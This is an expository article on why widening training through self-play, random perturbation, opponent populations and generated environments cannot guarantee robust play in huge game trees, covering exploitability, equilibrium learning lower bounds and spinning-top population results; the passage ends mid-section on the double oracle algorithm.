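# Limits of coverage-based training in vast strategy and state spaces

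## What coverage means and how training tries to achieve it

*Coverage* is the extent to which the situations an agent may meet in use also occurred, or had close equivalents, in its training. Coverage-based training methods aim to make game-playing and interactive agents robust by widening the range of situations they meet while they learn. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way. But such agents often do badly in conditions that were missing from their training. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes how easily they overfit to the simulations in which they learn. Developers respond by adding variety to the training, hoping that with enough of it the agent will meet few unfamiliar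 situations in use.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any interaction in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists draw a game played in turns as a tree. At each branching point, either a player or chance makes a move, and each leaf gives a payoff for every player. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) describes a single play as a path from the root to a leaf. A *state* is the situation at a branching point. In chess or Go, the state is in effect the position on the board. In poker, it includes cards that a player cannot see, so she has to act the same way in all the states she cannot tell apart. Her *co-players* are the other agents in the game, who are opponents if the game is competitive and partners if it is cooperative.

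A *policy*, or strategy, is an agent's rule for choosing actions in every situation, possibly with some randomness. A policy for Go therefore has to prescribe a move even in positions that no game will ever reach. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of decision points at roughly 10^14 for two-player limit Texas hold'em, 10^160 for the no-limit version and 10^170 for Go.

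A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the example of matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and the first wins a point from the second if the faces match and loses one if they differ. If the second player shows heads 70% of the time, the first player's best response is to show heads always, which earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show each face half the time.

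The 0.4 is the second player's *exploitability*, the amount a policy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent that best-responds to it. It equals v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is what equilibrium play earns, π is the policy and b(π) is the best response to it. Ordinary match results can understate exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, a small version of poker, and it lost 0.72 a game to a program close to equilibrium. A best response would have won about 2.39 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than the 2.37 available against a player who acts at random.

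Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in Go, because finding an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the program and train a second one to beat it. How much this attacker wins is a lower bound on exploitability, so a better attacker might find weaknesses that this one misses. They also point out that exploitability alone is a harsh measure, because a strong chess program with one hidden losing line scores the same as a program that resigns on the first move. The amount of training an attacker needs is a useful second measure.

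### Self-play and the states it leaves out

*Self-play* means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, for example, plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. The network then learns from the moves the search preferred and from the final result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games (one side's gain is the other's loss) with no hidden information. In other games, it can cycle and end in policies that are easy to exploit.

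In practice, a Go program cannot learn the right value of every position by visiting it, and the positions it does visit are a narrow selection. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain why in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Every training game starts from the opening position. For the first few turns, the program samples its moves at random, in proportion to how much the search favoured them. After that, it plays whichever move the search visited most. Random noise on the search's starting preferences adds some variety, but too much produces weak games to learn from, so designers keep it modest. Many games also end before reaching the deeper parts of the tree. And since both sides share one policy, a move the policy rates poorly is rarely played, so the agent gets little practice at answering it.

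Coverage can even shrink as learning succeeds. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) counted the states that an AlphaZero-style learner visited in a game with 4,257 states, few enough to enumerate. The count peaked at about 1,500, or 35%, and fell once learning converged, apart from occasional rebounds. The paper interprets this as efficient pruning, which is fair if the aim is to play well against a similar opponent, but the pruned states may be the ones that matter against an opponent who plays differently.

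Game theorists call a state *on-path* if it comes up when everybody follows their policies, and *off-path* if it arises only when someone departs from the play the agents were trained to expect. A Nash equilibrium barely constrains what a policy does off the path. Suppose player 1 can stop or blunder. If player 1 stops, both players get nothing. If player 1 blunders, player 2 chooses between taking 5 points from player 1 and taking none. "Player 1 stops; player 2 would take none" is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gains nothing by blundering and player 2 gains nothing by changing a plan she never carries out. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls such a plan rational "only in the very limited sense" that it cannot affect anybody's payoff. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, use a similar zero-sum game to show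 that equilibrium play may give back everything gained from an opponent's mistake.

That weakness is fairly benign, because player 2 still does no worse than the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium of the whole game guarantees this against any opponent, but training that visits only part of the game does not. Suppose two agents learn rock-paper-scissors from games in which nobody ever plays scissors. Paper beats rock, so both settle on paper. This is an exact equilibrium of the game they have seen, because neither can gain by switching to rock, but an opponent who plays scissors will beat them every round. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) explains that when agents learn from a fixed record of games, the observed actions form a smaller game inside the real one, and the agents can at best solve the smaller one. The paper calls that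 solution "conservative", which is reasonable as long as opponents also stick to the recorded actions.

Even in the states it visits, self-play may reach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Many learning rules only ensure that a player could not have done better in hindsight by playing one fixed action throughout. Garrido-Merchán shows that players who all learn this way approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which play is drawn from a shared distribution and no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. Two rock-paper-scissors players who always show the same hand, each hand a third of the time, satisfy this condition because both average zero and no fixed hand does better. But a player who could react to the hand about to appear would win every round. The formal lower bounds on learning in large games concern both kinds of equilibrium.

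### Three ways of widening training

The oldest remedy is to make players err on purpose. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed keeping only those equilibria that survive when players "tremble", meaning that they take every action with at least some small probability. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) summarises the idea as robustness to opponents' small mistakes. Trembles can settle a choice between actions that are equally good in the original game. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a player can choose an action that yields 1 only if her partner does as expected, or another that yields 1 whatever the partner does. The two are equal if the partner never errs, but if the partner slips one time in a hundred, they yield 0.99 and 1.00 on average, so the safe action is better. Reinforcement learning uses similar methods, such as taking a random action a small fraction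 of the time or adding noise to AlphaZero's search. Kroer and colleagues note that trembles guarantee visits to every part of the game tree. Their algorithm, which computes equilibria with trembles built in, found much stronger play in rarely reached situations, but it works on games that a computer can represent in full. A program that learns by playing sampled games can learn from a tremble only when it occurs in one of those games.

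A second approach, *population training*, varies the co-players. The agent meets a set of different opponents or partners, which may be its own past versions, separately trained agents or specialists built to exploit it. The simplest reason to do this is that self-play can cycle. An agent that trains only against its latest copy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, forgetting each strategy as it learns the next, whereas an agent that faces all three at once has to find a mixture. The population determines what the agent learns. Garrido-Merchán observes that training against one frozen opponent yields a policy that reasons one step ahead of that opponent, and training against that policy yields one that reasons two steps ahead of the original opponent. Keeping a store of past opponents gives a blend of these depths, weighted by how often training draws each opponent. In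 cooperative games, the aim is an agent that does not depend on its partner sharing its private habits.

*Environment generation* varies the task, such as the maze, racing track, terrain or rules, and keeps the co-players the same. The simplest version samples tasks at random. Jiang objects that random sampling needs arbitrary assumptions about which variations matter, and that as the design space grows it can become "combinatorially less likely" to sample an instance the agent would learn from. His alternative, *unsupervised environment design*, uses an algorithm to choose tasks with high regret, meaning those on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An impossible maze produces no regret because no agent could do better on it, so this method steers training towards tasks that are hard but solvable, where the agent still has something to learn.

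The starting position is also part of the environment, and changing it is a simple way to get past the opening. Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's variant of AlphaZero, begins many of its training games from an archive of positions that earlier games visited or that the search examined but did not play. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, it learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same number of training steps and beat it head to head. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) takes its starting states from recordings of players who handle the controls competently but need not be good strategists. In both methods, an earlier player or search had already reached the new starting positions. Wins over reference opponents and standard AlphaZero also do not show how the agent would perform against an opponent that deliberately looks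 for its weaknesses.

### How long chance takes to produce a particular deviation

Suppose a training program adds random perturbation by discarding the intended action with probability e before every move and picking uniformly among the A available ones instead. An action that the policy would never choose by itself then occurs with probability e/A. A particular sequence of k such actions, starting at a given point in the game, has probability (e/A)^k, so it occurs about once in (A/e)^k games.

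With A = 10 and e = 0.05, each unusual move has a 1-in-200 chance. A line of two appears once in 40,000 games, which is frequent by the standards of modern training. A line of four appears once in 200^4, or 1.6 billion, games, and a line of eight once in about 2.6 × 10^18. For comparison, Trudeau and Bowling report that AlphaZero needs hundreds of millions of training samples for superhuman play on the full-size Go board, where each sample is one position from a game. With 250 options per move instead of ten, which is closer to what a Go player faces, a line of four appears once in about 6 × 10^14 games.

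The estimate ignores the chance that a random reply by the opponent spoils the line, so the true wait is a little longer. If the same line would be equally instructive at any of a hundred points in a game, the wait is about a hundred times shorter, but a line of eight moves still takes over 10^16 games. Raising e also shortens the wait. At e = 0.2, a given line of four moves comes up about once every 6 million games, but one move in five is then random, and the agent spends its training learning to beat an opponent that often blunders. Even fully random play needs 10^8 games to produce a given line of eight.

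Populations and generated environments can make a particular line of play appear every time, through a co-player who follows it deliberately or a game that begins halfway along it. But someone has to put that co-player or starting position into the training set, and with ten options a move there are 10^8 lines of eight moves to choose from. The difficulty is then knowing which lines to include. An opponent who wants to win has an easier problem because it needs to find only one line that works. The researchers who defeated superhuman Go programs found theirs by searching for it.

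### Visiting a state and visiting one like it

So far, coverage has meant that the agent visited the state, but for an agent in use, what matters is whether training included a state similar enough for the network to generalize from. A program that had seen 10^15 Go positions, far more than any training run is likely to produce, would have seen one part in 10^155 of the decision points that Timbers and colleagues cite. After the opening, almost every position in a serious game is new to the program. AlphaZero still plays these positions superbly because its network generalizes from similar positions it saw in training. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) accordingly treats a very large number of games, search and added noise as ways to get a good variety of examples, and leaves the network to generalize from them.

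Counting visited states is a poor guide to that second kind of coverage. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), a robotics paper, trained a policy on 32 minutes of people playing with a block, some buttons, a drawer and a sliding door, then used the policy to generate many more hours of play. It divided the possible arrangements of these objects into bins and counted how many the data reached. Play generated in short episodes reached more bins than the same amount generated in long ones, but robots that learned from the long episodes did significantly better across 18 tasks. The setting has no opponent, so the result cannot settle anything about games, but it shows that data covering more states can be worse for training.

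Even if the network treated every line of eight unusual moves as equivalent, so that seeing one taught it to handle them all, perturbation would still discard eight moves in a row only once in (1/e)^8 games, or about 26 billion when e = 0.05. Generalizing across lines of the same length is therefore not enough. The agent has to learn what to do after eight unusual moves from games with only one or two, which are common in training.

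An agent trained on short fragments of an unusual line of play can sometimes plausibly handle the whole line. If each odd move simply wastes a turn, an agent that knows how to profit from one wasted turn probably knows how to profit from several. This training fails when the moves are harmless singly but dangerous together, because the fragments teach the agent to ignore them. A deliberate opponent has every reason to look for such lines. Whether the agent can handle a given deviation depends on what the network has learned, and researchers have no measure of distance between board positions that shows whether the network will treat them alike. In practice, they find out by playing the deviation against the agent and watching what it does.

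The question is whether perturbation, populations or generated tasks, in any practical amount, can give advanced agents close equivalents of the deviations they will meet, including those that other agents choose because they are damaging. The relevant evidence includes mathematical lower bounds, attacks on superhuman game programs, controlled experiments with populations and environments, tests of language models in unfamiliar games, comparisons between teaching a rule and adding more cases, and the record of agents in public use.

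## Lower bounds on learning equilibria in large and many-player games

A *sample-complexity lower bound* is a minimum number of plays that any learning method needs on at least one game in a given class. The bound holds however the method picks its plays, so it applies to random perturbation, populations and generated environments. It must refer to a class because a program that already contained the answer to a single game would need no plays. Theorists therefore construct a family of games that look nearly the same in play but have different equilibria. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove a typical result in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With fewer than a stated number of samples, any method has at least a one-in-four chance of ending more than ε away from equilibrium on some game in the family. Here ε is the accepted error, the most that any player may still gain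 by changing only her own policy.

The simplest such family consists of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, or about 100 when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when it is 0.01. In a game with S states and A actions in each, where one unknown action per state is slightly better than the rest, the learner has to run this test for every action in every state, which takes about S·A/ε² samples. Most of the bounds below have roughly this form, but the one for Nash equilibria among many players is far larger.

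### Nash equilibria among many players

Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, studied one-step games in which m players choose simultaneously and receive payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner has unlimited computing power. In each query it names one action for each player and sees everyone's exact payoff, and it can base each query on the earlier answers. With two actions per player, 2^m queries reveal the entire game. Chen, Cheng and Tang proved that, for some fixed ε, even a randomized learner needs 2^Ω(m/log m) queries to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Here Ω means "at least a constant times this, once m is large". Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, raised the bound to 2^Ω(m) and showed that it holds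 even if a small fixed fraction of the players can gain more than ε. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, restate it as exp(Ω(m)) samples for *general-sum* games, where the players' payoffs need not cancel out.

Thirty players with two actions each have only 60 actions between them, but 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, joint choices. A computer that played 10,000 games a second would get through all of them in 30 hours. With sixty players it would need 3.7 million years. These figures describe exhaustive search, whereas the theorem shows only that the required number of plays grows at least exponentially with the number of players, m. The exponent is c times m, where c is a constant whose value the notation doesn't specify. If c were 0.1, the bound would be 8 plays for thirty players and would reach a billion only at 300 players. The result therefore describes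 growth as players are added, but gives no usable figure for a game of six or ten.

Clever questions do not help because the equilibria of the hard games are hidden. A continuous function f from a cube to itself always has a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x. Rubinstein builds a game around such a function. One camp of players jointly picks a point x and earns most when x matches the other camp's point y. The other camp earns most when y matches f(x). The game is in equilibrium only when x = y = f(x), so finding an equilibrium means finding a fixed point. The function is built around a long, winding path through the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and its fixed points lie only where a path ends. Far from the path, f pushes every point in the same default direction, so a question asked there gives no hint of where the path runs. The learner has to follow the path step by step or find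 its end by chance among exponentially many corners.

In the previous section's terms, almost no joint choice in these games is a close equivalent of the ones that matter. The proof depends on the fact that experience from one part of the game does not transfer to others.

The bound also limits self-play. Babichenko proved an earlier exponential bound in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) and derived from it a limit on how fast *adaptive dynamics*, in which players keep adjusting to what they observe, can approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Many agents training against one another are an example of such dynamics. Chen, Cheng and Tang add that making k queries per step can cut the number of steps by at most a factor of k. If the number of queries needed doubles with each added player, running a million times as many games in parallel makes room for about twenty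 more players.

### Weaker equilibria cost far less

The exponential bound does not extend to coarse correlated equilibrium or to *correlated equilibrium*, which is stricter than the coarse version but weaker than Nash. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random draw recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deviating after hearing her recommendation. The rock-paper-scissors players who always show the same hand satisfy the coarse condition but not this one, because a player told to play rock knows that she should switch to paper.

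A learner can reach the coarse version without looking at joint choices. A player's *regret* after T rounds is the most she could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout. If every player's regret is below εT, then picking one of the T rounds at random and having everyone repeat their actions from it gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, because no player can gain more than ε on average by committing to a fixed action instead. To keep her regret low, a player only has to track how well her own actions do against what the others play. This takes on the order of A/ε² rounds for a player with A actions. For the thirty players above, with ε = 0.1, that comes to 200 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

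The same procedure does not yield a Nash equilibrium, because the remembered rounds are correlated and Nash players have to act independently. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, since each player's average policy over the rounds is close to a Nash policy.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to *Markov games*, which have many steps. The players move through S states over H steps, and their joint choice, together with chance, determines the next state. Earlier methods estimated the value of every joint choice in every state, which for ten players with ten actions each means ten billion numbers per state. V-learning stores a single value per state for each player and lets each player learn separately. Song and colleagues independently obtained nearly the same results. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li and colleagues,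 2022) introduced Q-FTRL, which reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium using a simulator that can start from any state.

In the table, A_i is the number of actions of player i, and A is the largest A_i. An episode is one full play of the game and contains H state transitions. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

| Goal and method | Plays | Action factor for ten players with ten actions |
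|---|---|---|
| Either equilibrium, by estimating the whole game with a simulator (Chen, Chi and colleagues) | H^4·S·(A_1 × … × A_m)/ε² transitions | 10,000,000,000 |
| Coarse correlated, by ordinary play (Jin and colleagues) | H^5·S·A/ε² episodes | 10 |
| Correlated, by ordinary play (Jin and colleagues) | H^5·S·A²/ε² episodes | 100 |
| Coarse correlated, by Q-FTRL with a simulator (Chen, Chi and colleagues) | H^4·S·(A_1 + … + A_m)/ε² transitions | 100 |
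| Lower bound for all of these goals (Jin and colleagues) | H^3·S·A/ε² episodes | 10 |

In the first row, "either equilibrium" means a Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium, and the count covers only samples. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game may still take an impractical amount of computation.

This saving limits how the trained agents can be used. In the version that Song and colleagues describe, training outputs a procedure for replaying the training itself. At each step a shared random draw selects an earlier episode, and all the players act on the policies they held in that episode. An agent can share the draw with the agents it trained with, but not with a stranger. The guarantee also applies only to the group as a whole. Each player has no reason to deviate while the others follow the procedure, but the guarantee does not cover how her part would perform with other players.

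Equilibrium play protects a player against any opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, an exact Nash equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by deviating alone. A player who keeps to her equilibrium strategy may still do badly if two opponents change their play together or if the others follow a different equilibrium.

### The number of states

Every row of the table contains the factor S, and no method can remove it in the *tabular* setting, where a learner treats each state as unrelated to the others. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) gives a short proof for two players. If one player has only a single action, the game is an ordinary learning problem for one agent, which was already known to need at least H^3·S·A/ε² episodes. The worst case for two-player games is therefore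 at least as hard.

This rules out learning large games one state at a time. AlphaZero trained on about 160 orders of magnitude fewer samples than Go has decision points. The theorem does not strictly apply to Go, because the hard games in the proof have unknown, random transitions, while Go's rules are known and deterministic. But an agent that learned about each position separately would still know nothing about positions it had not visited. AlphaZero relies on generalizing between positions, which the tabular bounds assume does not happen.

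In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), Cui, Zhang and Du assume that the value of an action to a player is approximately a weighted sum of d known features of the state and that action. Their method finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about m^5·H^13·d^6·log(A)/ε^6 samples, where d is the largest number of features that any player has. This formula does not depend on the number of states, but the number of samples is still far from practical. With two players (m = 2), ten steps (H = 10), ten features (d = 10) and an error of 1 point out of a possible 10 (ε = 1), it is about 3 × 10^20, before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, which a better method or a sharper proof could lower. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) pursues the same goal, also beyond the tabular setting.

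These results depend heavily on the assumption that the features describe the true values accurately. If they do so only to within an error ν, Cui, Zhang and Du guarantee a final error of at most ε + 2ν. More data reduces ε but not ν. In a trained network, ν would correspond to the network's systematic errors when it treats two situations as alike. Nobody can determine ν for a Go program in advance.

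Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, asked whether a single measure of a class of games determines how many plays a learner needs. They assume that the learner has a list of candidate games, one of which is the true one. For a single agent, such a measure exists, up to logarithmic factors and as long as the list is not too long. For two or more agents, their best upper bound can be as large as the square of their best lower bound, so the bounds might show only that a class needs between a thousand and a million plays.

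They then proved that no measure based only on payoffs and pairwise distances between games can close the gap. They constructed two classes of two-player zero-sum games and matched them one to one. Matched games have the same average payoffs, and any two games in the first class are as hard to tell apart from their observations as their counterparts in the second. Any such measure therefore has the same value for both classes. But finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes about 1/ε rounds in the first class and about 1/ε² in the second, which is 100 versus 10,000 when ε = 0.01.

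The difficulty is related to one that every multi-agent learner faces. Foster and colleagues show that learning an equilibrium is formally equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the agent never sees its reward. Here the reward is closeness to equilibrium, which depends on what each player would have gained by deviating, and ordinary play does not provide this information. The theorem is much weaker than the exponential bound for Nash equilibria, since it concerns at worst a squaring of the training required. For developers, it means that summary statistics of a family of games may not show how much training is enough.

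### Ordinary play and simulators that can be reset

These results involve two kinds of access to a game. In ordinary play, every episode begins at a fixed starting state, and the learner sees only the states that the players' choices and chance lead to. With a resettable simulator, called a *generative model*, the learner can choose any state, joint action and step and observe what follows. A learner limited to a fixed record of games has neither kind of access. Jin and colleagues note that assuming a simulator makes exploration easier, because the learner no longer has to reach each state through play.

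In the table, resets do not dramatically cut the number of plays. The bounds with and without a simulator are both proportional to S and differ mainly in powers of H. The guarantees, however, have different meanings. Song and colleagues measure the gap to equilibrium from the starting state. Suppose that the dice lead one game in a thousand to a position where the agent loses 5 points more than it should. That position adds only 0.005 to the gap, so a policy that passes at ε = 0.01 can be this bad there. Learning from ordinary play takes a manageable number of plays partly because the guarantee does not require the agent to play rare positions well.

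The gap compares the policies with each player's best response, so it gives full weight to any position, even an off-path one, that an opponent can force by herself and profit from. If a Go program had an approximate equilibrium policy from the opening position, no opponent could gain much by steering it into unusual positions. The guarantee does not cover positions that arise only when the agent itself slips or two co-players deviate together. It also does not cover the fairly benign case from the previous section, in which an opponent loses at least as much by her mistake as the agent's poor reply gives back.

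*Refined* equilibria avoid these problems by requiring good play in every state. The best known is the *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, a set of policies that remains a Nash equilibrium when play begins from any state, including states the policies would never reach. A simulator suits this requirement because it lets a learner start at any step, so the learner can require equally good play at later steps too. Chen, Chi and colleagues define the gap in their simulator setting as the worst case over all initial states. Q-FTRL spends the same number of rounds in every state at every step, however unlikely play is to reach it.

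The same demand can be infeasible to meet through ordinary play alone. If a state lies behind eight chance events, each with probability one in ten, the learner sees it on average once in 10^8 episodes no matter how it plays, and it needs many visits to learn anything. It can learn nothing about a state that chance never produces. The trembles of the previous section help only with states that players' choices can reach, and only at the rates worked out there.

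Board games and video games usually allow resets, and Go-Exploit uses them, but the learner must still choose which of the many possible states to reset to. A learner playing with people or other companies' agents usually cannot return to the middle of an interaction and try another move.

### Games with more structure than the worst case

A worst-case lower bound shows that at least one game in its class is hard to learn, but that game may be unlike any that people play. The bound that grows exponentially with the number of players is not a significant obstacle in two-player games such as chess and Go, and V-learning can find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in about H^5·S·A/ε² episodes.

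Some many-player games are tractable too. In a *Markov potential game*, whenever a player changes her policy, a single function called the potential changes by the same amount as her payoff. The most important examples are games in which all players share one reward. Song and colleagues' algorithm trains each player in turn to a near-best response while the others' policies stay fixed, keeps only the change that helped its player most, and repeats. Each accepted change raises the potential, which has an upper limit, so the process must stop, and it stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium. For thirty players with two actions each, in a one-step game with ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs at most about 1.8 million plays, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and this bound grows with only the square of the number of players. The result does not determine which equilibrium the players reach,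 so a team may settle on a poor convention, or on a good one that outsiders do not share.

Learning equilibria is also easier when players have little influence on one another's payoffs. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) describes games with two actions per player in which no player can change another's payoff by more than 1/n, where n is the number of players. A randomized method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games with a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of n. The approximation is coarse because a player might still gain an eighth of the payoff range by deviating. Road traffic and large markets are plausibly closer to this case than to Rubinstein's hidden path, although a few large participants would break the assumption.

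A third kind of structure is a short description. The hard games of the exponential bound are arbitrary tables of payoffs, with a billion entries per player when there are thirty players. Games that people play have rules that fit on a few pages. Suppose each pair among the thirty players plays a separate two-by-two game, and a player's payoff is the sum over her pairs. There are 435 pairs with four outcomes each, so the payoffs for 1,740 outcomes define the whole game, and a learner could estimate them from a modest number of plays. Rubinstein cites an algorithm by Goldberg and Roth that needs only polynomially many payoff queries in any game with a short description.

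However, their algorithm takes exponential computing time, which appears hard to avoid. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for pairwise games in which each player has only three neighbours. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. So in games with short rules, the obstacle is computation rather than information. More varied training data would not remove it, though particular games may still be easy to solve.

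These theorems rule out a general guarantee that enough variety in training will produce equilibrium play in every many-player game with reasonable resources. They don't show whether Diplomacy, StarCraft or a negotiation between software agents is easy or hard. A developer who expects varied training to work in a particular game is assuming that the game has helpful structure and that the network can find it, and has to test both assumptions by experiment.

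## How many opponents a population needs in competitive games

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go or StarCraft, the population size an agent needs depends mainly on how many of the game's policies form cycles, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. The exponential bound for many players does not apply to these games.

In rock-paper-scissors, each hand beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the hands cannot be ranked by strength. Game theorists call such a relation *non-transitive*. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. An agent for a transitive game needs only one training opponent, its own latest version, because whatever beats that version also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained this way just cycles through the three hands. Two opponents are not enough either. If the agent meets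 rock and scissors equally often, its best strategy is to always play rock, which earns half a point a game but loses every game to paper. The population needs all three opponents, because a fixed choice gains nothing on average when the agent meets them equally often.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. In their construction, each player first fills a separate 180-point half of the board. There are more than 2^1000 orders for doing this, so a policy can encode an identity number in the order it uses. Each policy also reads its opponent's number and looks up the winner in a fixed table, and the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any results, it can contain a cycle.

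No population could cover a cycle of that length, but the policies in it deliberately lose when they see a certain signal, which no serious player does. Czarnecki and colleagues place these policies at middling strength, well below good play. The useful question for training is how many policies beat one another in a cycle when all of them are trying to win.

### Spinning tops and Nash clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many policies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few policies lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards the strongest policies. They argue that people keep playing a game if practice makes them better and several styles are worth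 trying, and that style matters less as players improve.

*Nash clustering* measures the width. It starts from a table of results between all the policies under study and finds a Nash equilibrium, which is usually a mixture. The policies that the equilibrium plays with positive probability form the first cluster. The method then removes them, finds an equilibrium among the remaining policies to get the second cluster, and continues until none are left. For example, if a game's four policies are rock, paper, scissors and an expert policy that beats all three, the expert is the first cluster and the other three are the second.

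Clusters matter for training because of a short theorem. If a population contains every member of some cluster, then any new policy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger cluster. This is because the cluster's equilibrium mixture does not lose to any policy in that cluster or a weaker one, and a policy that beats each member separately also beats the mixture. In the example, only the expert beats rock, paper and scissors. Containing the whole cluster is sufficient but not necessary, since a population of rock and paper would also work because no single hand beats both.

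Czarnecki and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. They prove that a population as large as the widest layer is enough to reach the top, provided each new policy beats every current member and replaces one of them. A population that starts above the widest layer can be smaller, because the layers ahead of it are narrower. Search, imitation of human games and a well-chosen network all help an agent start in a higher layer. But finding the width of the widest layer requires searching the whole game tree, which would make the population unnecessary.

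### Tests in nine games and in human chess

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. Eight were small: Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, 3×3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. For each of these games they generated about 2,000 policies, mostly programs that searched up to nine moves ahead, each in 50 versions that made different random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose. Removing duplicates left around 1,000 policies per game, and they played all of these against one another. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of about 900 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar project.

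All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. Training was then simulated with populations of different sizes. Each population began with the weakest policies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest available policy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the strongest policies in almost every experiment.

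Training here meant looking up a policy in a finished table of results, so it always found an improvement if the table contained one. The table also held only a tiny sample of the possible policies, since even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the shape describes AlphaStar's league and not necessarily StarCraft itself, because each agent was trained to beat earlier ones.

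Some artificial games did not follow this pattern. In one purely cyclic game, no population size stopped the cycling. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play became stronger. Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, seemed to behave the same way. The researchers treat these as games designed for study rather than enjoyment. But Blotto and Kuhn poker both reward unpredictability, so a strong player has to mix many policies. Full-size poker, bidding and other contests in which players hide what they are doing may therefore lack the narrow top.

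Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the analysis with human play. They collected over a billion games from two online servers, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. The clusters were largest among players rated 1300 to 1700, and none had many more than 50 members. In the same kind of simulated training as before, populations of 50 or more converged to the strongest play.

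Training against 50 opponents would take little compute, but the study treats everyone within a band of ratings as a single "policy" and uses the average score between two bands as their result. Averaging removes most of the differences in style that make one player awkward for another, and no cluster can contain more members than there are bands. Where the data had no games between two bands, the researchers filled in the score predicted by the rating formula, which is transitive by construction. Noise could instead make clusters look larger, because neighbouring bands are nearly equal and a small error can make them look like a cycle. The figure of 50 therefore describes rating groups on two websites, and the number of distinct styles in chess could be far higher. Sanjaya and colleagues also caution that covering a cluster guarantees a stronger next policy, but the population that includes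 this new policy may not cover any cluster, so the population size needed can differ from the size of the largest cluster.

### Double oracle and the bigger-number game

The simulated populations had a fixed size, whereas the *double oracle* algorithm adds policies until it finds an equilibrium. Each player begins with one policy. At every step, the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game restricted to the policies found so far. It then searches all policies in the full game for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and adds it to the population. When neither best response improves the player's payoff, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must eventually stop because the number of policies is finite.

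In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct games where the number of states is proportional to k but the double oracle algorithm takes about 2^k steps. In their main example, the bigger-number game, both players secretly choose a number. The player with the bigger number wins one point from the other, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. Equal numbers score nothing.

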